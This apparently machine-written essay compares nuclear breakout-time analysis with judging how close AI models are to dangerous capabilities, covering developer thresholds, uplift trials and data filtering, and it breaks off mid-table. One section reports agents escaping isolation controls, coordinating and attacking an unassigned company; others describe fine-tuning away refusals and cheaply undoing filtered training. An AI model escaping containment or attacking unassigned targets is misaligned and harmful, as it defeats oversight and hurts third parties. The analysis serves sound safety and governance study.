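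The deal's expiry dates were a more basic weakness. The limit on centrifuges was due to loosen from January 2026, which would have let Iran install more and better machines, while the cap on the stockpile would have lasted until about 2031. Obama conceded that Iran's breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal, but said the United States would know much more about the program by then and could still use force. Better knowledge might speed up detection, but hardly any response can be fast enough once breakout takes only days.

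The limits also could not undo what Iran's engineers learned. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits and gained experience with advanced centrifuges. State Department officials later told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran returned to all the original limits, its breakout time would be less than a year. The same limits on its stockpile and centrifuges would have given less warning than in 2016.

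The limits also could not make other governments respond. From July 2019 the IAEA reported Iran's breaches as they happened, but breakout time still fell from a year to less than a week over the next six years. Iran advanced in steps too small to provoke an attack, and the United States had weakened its own case by leaving the nuclear deal first. A limit meant to leave a year's warning works only if someone acts when the warning time starts to shrink, well before anyone builds a weapon.

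### What the loss of inspections did to the warning time

By early 2025, breakout at Iran's declared plants would have taken less than a week. The goal for detecting a diversion was one month, so the requirement that breakout take longer than detection could no longer be met there.

The bombing that June lengthened the breakout time by wrecking the known enrichment plants, but it also lengthened the detection time. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors had reached only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant, in the months the report covers.

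Satellites are a partial substitute. In February 2026 the agency told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Foreign intelligence services may know more, but the Associated Press reported in November that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the program, which suggests that it lacked information it wanted.

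If the 60 percent uranium and some stored centrifuges survived, Iran could produce material for a weapon in one to three months, by CSIS's estimate. Allowing two weeks for a military response, intelligence agencies would have roughly two to 11 weeks to notice that Iran had started. That could be more warning than inspectors could have given before the bombing, but only if Iran has not started yet. After 17 months without inspections, outsiders cannot be sure of that, and some of the warning time may already have gone.

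Restoring access would solve part of the problem fairly quickly. Inspectors had directly verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, and the other eight are an estimate. That would give them a reliable figure to compare with what they found. They have had no such figure for centrifuges since 2021, so even a full count of the uranium would not show whether Iran had the machines for a secret plant.

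### A breakout time for AI

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same rule to an international pause in AI development. Governments would restrict models before they become dangerous, setting the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. The two-to-three-year target is meant to keep the true breakout time to at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. According to the proposal, it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

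The limit would combine several controls, as the Iran deal did. Governments could allow stronger models if they allowed fewer of the specialized chips used for training, or the reverse. They could also tighten the limit if someone leaked a more efficient training method. This flexibility would improve on the Iran deal, whose limits were due to loosen on fixed dates regardless of what Iran had learned.

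The proposal's target would be hard to reach, judging by its own estimates. Its author thinks fully self-improving AI may be only one to two years away at the current pace, which is already short of the target. The proposal would therefore delete some of the strongest models. But anyone can download the best open models, which trail the strongest by six to eight months, so deletion would set a violator back by at most that long. Adding the two figures gives a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years. Most of the margin would have to come from restricting chips.

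### Does enrichment really progress evenly?

According to the proposal, a longer warning time is needed because AI progress speeds up as each model helps researchers build the next, whereas each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model would then take less time than the fifth before it.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons-grade, about 90 percent, comes at the start. Once a batch reaches 60 percent, only about 2 percent of the work remains, so the same centrifuges can finish it very quickly. A limit that looks safely short of 90 percent may therefore leave almost no warning. Uranium is a good precedent for setting a limit early, as the Iran deal did with its cap of 3.67 percent.

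With the same centrifuges, enriching natural uranium for a second bomb takes as long as it did for the first, because the uranium already enriched doesn't make the machines work faster. An AI model, by contrast, can speed up the research that produces its successor, so the rate of progress changes, and nobody knows by how much.

Suppose a dangerous capability is ten research steps away and the first takes four months. At a constant pace, all ten take 40 months. If each step takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 30 percent less, it is 13. An analyst who knew exactly how many steps remained could still be wrong about the total time by a factor of two or three. For uranium, the formula gives the remaining work, and most of the uncertainty is about the uranium stock and the enrichment machines. A wider margin for AI is therefore reasonable,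 though two to three years is still a guess.

### Counting chips instead of centrifuges

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how governments could check a ban on large training runs. Under one approach, data centers would keep records of what their chips were doing, and inspectors would verify enough of them to show that too few chip-hours were left for a banned run. The calculation resembles the one for centrifuges:

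time for a secret run = chip-hours the run needs ÷ number of unchecked chips

Suppose a banned run would take 100,000 advanced chips three months, and inspectors have lost track of 5,000 chips. Those chips would need five years to finish the run, if they could finish it at all. But the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year as researchers find better training methods. At that rate, a run begun a year later would take 20 months, and one begun a year after that would take less than seven. A limit that made a banned run take a hundred times longer would lose that advantage in a little over four years.

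The Iran deal had the same problem with knowledge, but here it develops faster. Governments could respond by permitting fewer chips every year, or by banning research into more efficient training, as the September 2026 proposal would. Both would be difficult. A government can count chips, but a better training method may be only an idea and some code. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the methods may improve even faster if AI takes over more of this research.

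Secret sites would be a problem here too. A violator might split a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of that size. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers. Baker's account of nuclear inspections supports this advice, since inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities missed the undeclared ones.

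### Buffers and re-testing by developers

AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide how often to test their models. A model that passes a safety test may become dangerous before the next one if the developer trains it further or users find better ways to elicit what it can do. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required a new full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with gains from better methods.

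The two conditions cover different routes to a dangerous capability. If training methods improved threefold a year, a developer that added no chips would reach the fourfold mark after about 15 months, so the six-month condition would usually apply first. A developer adding chips rapidly could reach the fourfold mark much sooner, and tests scheduled only by the calendar would then come too late.

Neither condition includes the time needed to respond. If stronger security takes a year to build, a test that gives six months' warning comes too late unless the developer is willing to pause until the security is ready. The developer has a great advantage over an inspector in Iran because it can halt its own training or withhold a model almost at once. It loses that advantage if it releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, or if someone steals them. After that,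 other people can keep improving the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

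## How AI developers decide that a model has a dangerous capability

A developer that tests its models on a schedule must also decide which results would count as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that defines capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. Governments argue with one another about when a state "has" the bomb, though they have never agreed. Each AI company, by contrast, writes its own definition, applies it to its own models and chooses its own response.

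### Three sets of thresholds

The table compares the main thresholds for biological and cyber harm in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes tighter security and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

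| Threshold | Who would cause the harm | What the model must be able to do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it | Keeps its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit | Extends protections of that strength to more uses, and advises policymakers |
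| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give them meaningful help in creating a known threat | Withholds the model until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Possibly nobody but the model | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Requires safeguards during development as well |
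| Google DeepMind, biology and other weapons of mass destruction | People with low to medium resources | Add expected harm "at severe scale" | Tightens security, and reviews a written safety argument before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Any attacker | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | The same |

The three companies' biological thresholds are fairly similar, focusing on people with limited skills or resources who could do things with a model's help that they could not do alone. Their cyber thresholds differ much more. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that needs no human help, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold describes one that helps an attacker. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so one of its models could become very good at cyberattacks without crossing a threshold for them.

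Google DeepMind's wording is also the hardest to test. Anthropic and OpenAI describe what somebody could do with the model, but Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause it. Suppose 200 people a year would attempt a biological attack, and a model raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 a year. If only two people a year would try, the same model would add a hundredth as much expected harm. This definition is closer to what the public cares about, but developers cannot learn the number of would-be attackers by testing a model.

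A threshold for uplift also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, and OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021. An old baseline is sensible because if developers compared each model with last month's, no model might ever add enough uplift to cross the threshold. But when Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may take into account that rivals have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

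Anthropic has weakened its promised response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but under the new policy crossing a threshold no longer has a fixed consequence.

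### Showing the capability, or failing to rule it out

A company can apply any of these thresholds using either of two standards of proof. Under a demonstration standard, it says that a model has a capability only after demonstrating it. Under a rule-out standard, it acts once it can no longer show that the model lacks the capability.

The best-known decisions of 2025 used the rule-out standard. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for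 Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released without ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024, a controlled trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift.

The trend justified concern, but the trial could not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's definition covered making and using a weapon and the participants produced only plans. The definition also did not place the threshold between 1.70 and 2.53, so the company had to use its judgment.

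In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its tests included question sets on biological knowledge and on fixing laboratory problems. OpenAI had said in June that its models were approaching the High level and had described the safeguards it was preparing.

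The latest comparable decision concerned cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

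Less than four weeks later, OpenAI moved from one standard to the other. Its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, reports that after further tests the company believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks that exploited them.

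This is much stronger evidence than a score on a question set, but it covers only part of the definition. A browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the rating must also depend on other tests or on extrapolation. OpenAI's wording also shifted slightly, from a model that works without human intervention in the definition to one that works without a person guiding each step in the September announcement. Hymans had a similar difficulty with North Korea's weak first nuclear test, since experts still had to decide whether the explosion counted.

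### The mistakes each standard invites

The demonstration standard resembles waiting for a nuclear test. It produces few false alarms, because a working attack on real software is hard to explain away, but when it errs, it usually does so by identifying a capability too late. A developer may fail to bring out an ability that a more patient or better-funded user will find, just as Israel built an arsenal without a confirmed test.

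The rule-out standard is closer to treating a bomb's worth of material as a bomb, and the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity is a rule-out standard. A government using this standard acts earlier, but it will sometimes mistake material for a weapon, as it would with Japan's plutonium. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that knows a great deal of biology but cannot get a novice through the laboratory work.

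A judgment that a capability can no longer be ruled out is much more convincing when positive evidence prompts it. Around the end of 1999, the CIA stopped ruling out an Iranian bomb even though it had no new intelligence. By contrast, OpenAI's decision in August 2026 followed a large improvement in Astra's results, and further tests soon supported it. This is only one case, and OpenAI made both the initial judgment and the later one, but it shows that the rule-out standard can give useful warning.

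The two kinds of mistake also have different costs for AI developers than for governments. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has a dangerous capability, that safeguards would then prevent a loss of L, and that they cost C. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above half a percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might sensibly add safeguards to a model that probably isn't dangerous. The company can also remove the safeguards later, whereas a government that bombs a neighbor on the same reasoning cannot undo the attack, so it needs much better evidence.

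OpenAI's August announcement gave no probability for Astra. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. Both might justify the same classifiers, but probably not the same decision about a long pause. The standard will also become less useful as models improve, because if developers cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in any new model, it will no longer help identify which models need the most attention.

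In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) also wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a good solution because the company could assess the risk without first settling a doubtful classification.

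### From a written plan to laboratory work

Most evidence about biological thresholds comes from proxy tasks, which are easier or safer to test than the harm itself. Two studies show how much the choice of task matters.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a study, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which people without expertise wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute rates protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing, and it has checked selected protocols in a laboratory. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

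Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, or a success rate of 54 percent. If half the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been 82 percent. Either would be a large improvement in writing protocols, but neither result would show whether anyone could have followed them.

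In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

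Participants could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

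The researchers had expected much higher success rates, and planned for 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27 and 12 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant effect does not rule out an effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage of the work. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that this group was 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

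We can still use the trial to check whether the advantage in writing protocols carried over in full to the core tasks. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing those tasks by 4.7, the institute's main estimate, about 19 of the 77 people using them should have finished, given the internet group's success rate. That would be 3.8 times the internet group's rate, well above the top of the trial's interval. Multiplying the odds by 2.8, the bottom of the institute's range, would give 2.5 times the rate, which is just inside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the institute's main estimate, but not against every effect in its range. This comparison treats the internet group's low success rate as exact, although only five people in that group finished.

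Both studies may be right, because laboratory work requires more than a plan. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and that beginners had trouble getting correct answers from them. Beginners with and without a model named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge in weapons work, since a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. But even people without a model did well at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because the technique is hard to describe. Experts had misjudged which steps would stop a beginner, just as foreign analysts misjudged Iraq's path to enrichment.

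In another trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems entirely at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on several tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such results that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

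The laboratory trial began weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, one of the models used in it. With hindsight, the safeguards may have come earlier than a demonstration standard would have required. The trial doesn't show that they were unnecessary, because a determined attacker could have more than the trial's eight weeks and better training in using the models. About 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although the models could have used one. The trial's upper bound on the effect also applies only to the models of mid-2025, and stronger ones were available by late 2026. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

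### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave an unplanned demonstration of their cyber abilities during a test of those abilities. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, so that it could see everything they were able to do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and, without being told to target it, those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

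No OpenAI model had a Critical cyber rating at the time. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and has stated that Astra was not involved in the break-in. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can be rated High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, so the company had already attributed roughly this degree of skill to its best models.

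The agents' behavior during the break-in was more surprising than their skill at exploiting flaws. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. A test of one model's ability to exploit a flaw would not measure what hundreds of copies can do together, or whether they will attack a target they weren't assigned. Even if OpenAI rated the skill correctly, the rating could be a poor guide to how dangerous the test was to run.

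The incident has some of the advantages of a nuclear test as evidence, because the target was real and outsiders could investigate what happened. It does not prove that the agents had reached the Critical level, since that would require success against many hardened systems or a new kind of attack on hardened targets. But it makes a standard that requires a demonstration look less safe than it does in theory. This demonstration happened by accident and harmed another company, whereas a government can usually choose the time and place of a nuclear test.

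The incident also affected later decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, cites both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing use.

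### Companies judging their own models

A developer loses money and time if it finds that its own model is dangerous, so there is reason to distrust its judgment. Developers' policies mostly leave the decision inside the company. At OpenAI, internal leaders in the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides, and the company admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A review on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the latest version but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

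Anthropic has more detailed rules for outside review, but they have large gaps. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. The company must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information. A finding about biological weapons does not trigger a review by itself, although the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can ask for one. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

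The decisions described above seem at first to count against the objection. Anthropic and OpenAI each declared a possible danger before they had proved it, and accepted burdens as a result. Publicity may be part of the motive, since calling a model dangerously powerful can also be good advertising, but a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to pause its own research or use a fifth more computing power for monitoring.

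The objection is stronger when a developer concludes that a model is safely below a danger threshold, because that decision attracts no attention. When a developer announces that a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can ask for the evidence and rivals can check their own models. But they may never learn how thoroughly a developer tested a model it judged to be below the threshold, and a mistake could stay hidden until someone misuses the model. Just as a list of known nuclear plants cannot show how many others are secret, announced warnings cannot show how often developers miss a dangerous capability.

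Developers can also change their definitions. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that a model approached its highest cyber level. These changes are not necessarily self-serving, since a definition written before such models existed may well need correcting. But a state under IAEA safeguards cannot change the significant quantity after inspectors have weighed its uranium. The wording also matters outside the companies because, as GovAI notes, their frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

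Still, developers know things that outsiders do not, because they can test a model during training and without its safeguards, and they have records of how it behaves when used inside the company. An inspector who saw only the public product would probably underestimate the model. The best arrangement would give independent testers the same access and let them publish what they find. Some of this already happens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Those testers can challenge OpenAI's conclusions, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

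OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous. This would make the rule-out standard the norm, because a developer would have to argue that continuing was safe instead of waiting for evidence that it was not. The conflict of interest would remain unless someone outside the company could reject the argument.

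## Measuring how far a model is from a dangerous capability

A developer's capability threshold separates models only into those above it and those below it, so a model that needs a weekend of extra work to cross it is grouped with one that needs years. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with states that had not tested a bomb, and they used breakout time to distinguish them. Some writers on AI use the term for how quickly a country could resume dangerous development after an international halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that this time may be very short. Judging how close an existing model is to a dangerous capability requires a different measure, and researchers have not agreed on one.

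### A definition of distance

An analyst can build such a measure from the parts of breakout time. The version below is a construction for this comparison and not an established standard. A model's distance from a dangerous capability is the least time or cost that a named actor, starting from that model with stated resources, would need to reach a stated success rate on a stated harmful task. In terms of time:

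distance = the smallest t for which P(t) ≥ s

P(t) is the probability that the actor succeeds at the task after working with the model for time t, and s is the chosen success rate. A distance in dollars works the same way.

Because attackers can try again, an estimate must include the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. The estimate also needs a date, because the minimum time required depends on which methods people know.

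The closest published idea to a measure of a model's distance from a dangerous capability is in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. An actor's money, expertise, equipment and access are the rungs already in place, and a model may add some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore bring a trained expert to the gate but leave a novice far below it. CSIS wants the US government to measure this "distance to harm" by comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model. The paper doesn't propose a unit, but time or cost would work.

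### One model and three actors

Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. The harmful task is to take control of test networks that imitate a power company's, and an actor must succeed on at least half of them with one attempt at each. Power companies would need 26 weeks to notice the danger and strengthen their defenses, so any actor less than 26 weeks from reaching that success rate is past the threshold. All the numbers are invented.

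| Weeks of work remaining | Novice with $2,000 | Criminal group with $200,000 | State agency with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the refusals | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Building software tools for the model | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Training it further | 46 | 21 | 3 |
| Distance | 80 | 30 | 4 |
| Position | Far | Near | Over the line |
| Distance without the model | More than 500 | 100 | 6 |

A developer could truthfully describe this model as 80 weeks from the capability or as four, depending on the actor. The shortest distance may not be the most important, as the last row shows. The agency is past the threshold with or without the model, and the model saves it only two weeks. The model saves the criminal group 70 weeks, so it adds far more to the danger from that group.

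Suppose someone publishes free software tools that reduce the second row to one week for anyone who lacks them. The criminal group's distance falls to 23 weeks and it crosses the line, although nobody has changed the model. If the group then posts its finished version online, the novice only needs to download it and learn to use it. The novice's distance therefore depends partly on whether a more capable actor is willing to share. Nuclear weapons differ in this respect, because a state with a bomb could give another state the design but could not copy the bomb itself.

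If the company had kept the weights private, the three could have trained the model further only by stealing it or using a training service that the company controls. Their distances would then depend mainly on whether they could get around the company's safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI came close to measuring how far a model is from a dangerous capability in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imitated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model of similar quality from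 scratch.

Researchers first rewarded a released model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version exceeded the expert baseline of 20 percent. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from browsing, so the original score was a poor measure of what the model could do. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

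Cybersecurity training achieved much less. After training on 264 practice hacking challenges, gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No model tested succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss mismanaged its time, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not the obstacle.

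These are general weaknesses of an AI agent, so ordinary progress in making agents more reliable could have brought the model closer to a dangerous capability without any further training in hacking. Eleven months later, newer OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. This shows how quickly a reassuring result about one model can stop being true of the field, though it doesn't show what gpt-oss itself could have become.

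Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated from the model's scores to estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. The same model could therefore be near one cyber capability and far from another that requires similar skills.

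The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and no better on its cyber tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

A breakout calculation fixes the endpoint and works out the time, whereas OpenAI's test fixed the effort and measured how far the model got. If the model had reached the threshold, OpenAI would have known that this much effort was enough. The model's failure to reach it is weaker evidence, because another team might know a more efficient method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that they did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI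 had filtered out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that standard tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and asks developers to consider the range of modified versions that others might make.

Breakout estimates tend to overstate how close a state is to a bomb, since a real dash would probably take longer than the calculated minimum. OpenAI's tests may instead understate how close a model is to a dangerous capability, because a real attacker might do better than the company's testers.

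OpenAI also justified releasing gpt-oss by pointing out that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much one release adds to the danger. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step. Iran's enrichment program also advanced in small steps.

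### The price of undoing filtered training

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text instead of teaching the model to refuse. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, and researchers can measure how much further training that takes. These experiments are the closest to a breakout calculation because they define an endpoint.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained certain biological terms. These filtered models knew much less about the biology in question but did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The team then trained the filtered models further on the kind of scientific text they had missed. They resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) of this training, on about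 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount the models resisted, so full recovery may cost somewhat more. Neither figure includes the work of finding suitable text or learning to train a model, which might be the larger obstacle for a novice.

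The filtered models also answered biology questions well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. A safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful material reduced this problem, but no defense withstood further training combined with supplied text. An attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it, so this weakness matters less than it might seem.

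Researchers have since looked for ways to increase the distance. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show real dangers. Their largest filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

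The factor of 7,000 overstates how hard the filter is to undo, because an attacker who starts with the finished model keeps everything else it has learned, including grammar and biology, and has to add only the medical knowledge. Filtering still held up better against further training than trying to erase medical knowledge from a trained model. Restoring the filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as restoring the other model's.

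*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) added active suppression to filtering. While the models trained on the filtered text, the researchers periodically adjusted them to be worse at predicting the removed medical text. A model with about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage was about twentyfold, but only threefold for a model about a ninth as large, which suggests that the method may work better as models grow. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the amount used in the original training.

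Maiwald and colleagues measured this distance in dollars. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of words. Restoring the lost performance cost less than 15 cents for the smallest models, about $15 for one with 650 million parameters, and between $47 and $79 for one with three billion. They suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but it would have to rise a great deal to stop the criminal group in the example, let alone a state.

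Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The experiments' designs may explain part of the difference, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, nobody can safely extrapolate either result to the largest models.

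| Starting model | Endpoint | Distance found |
|---|---|---|
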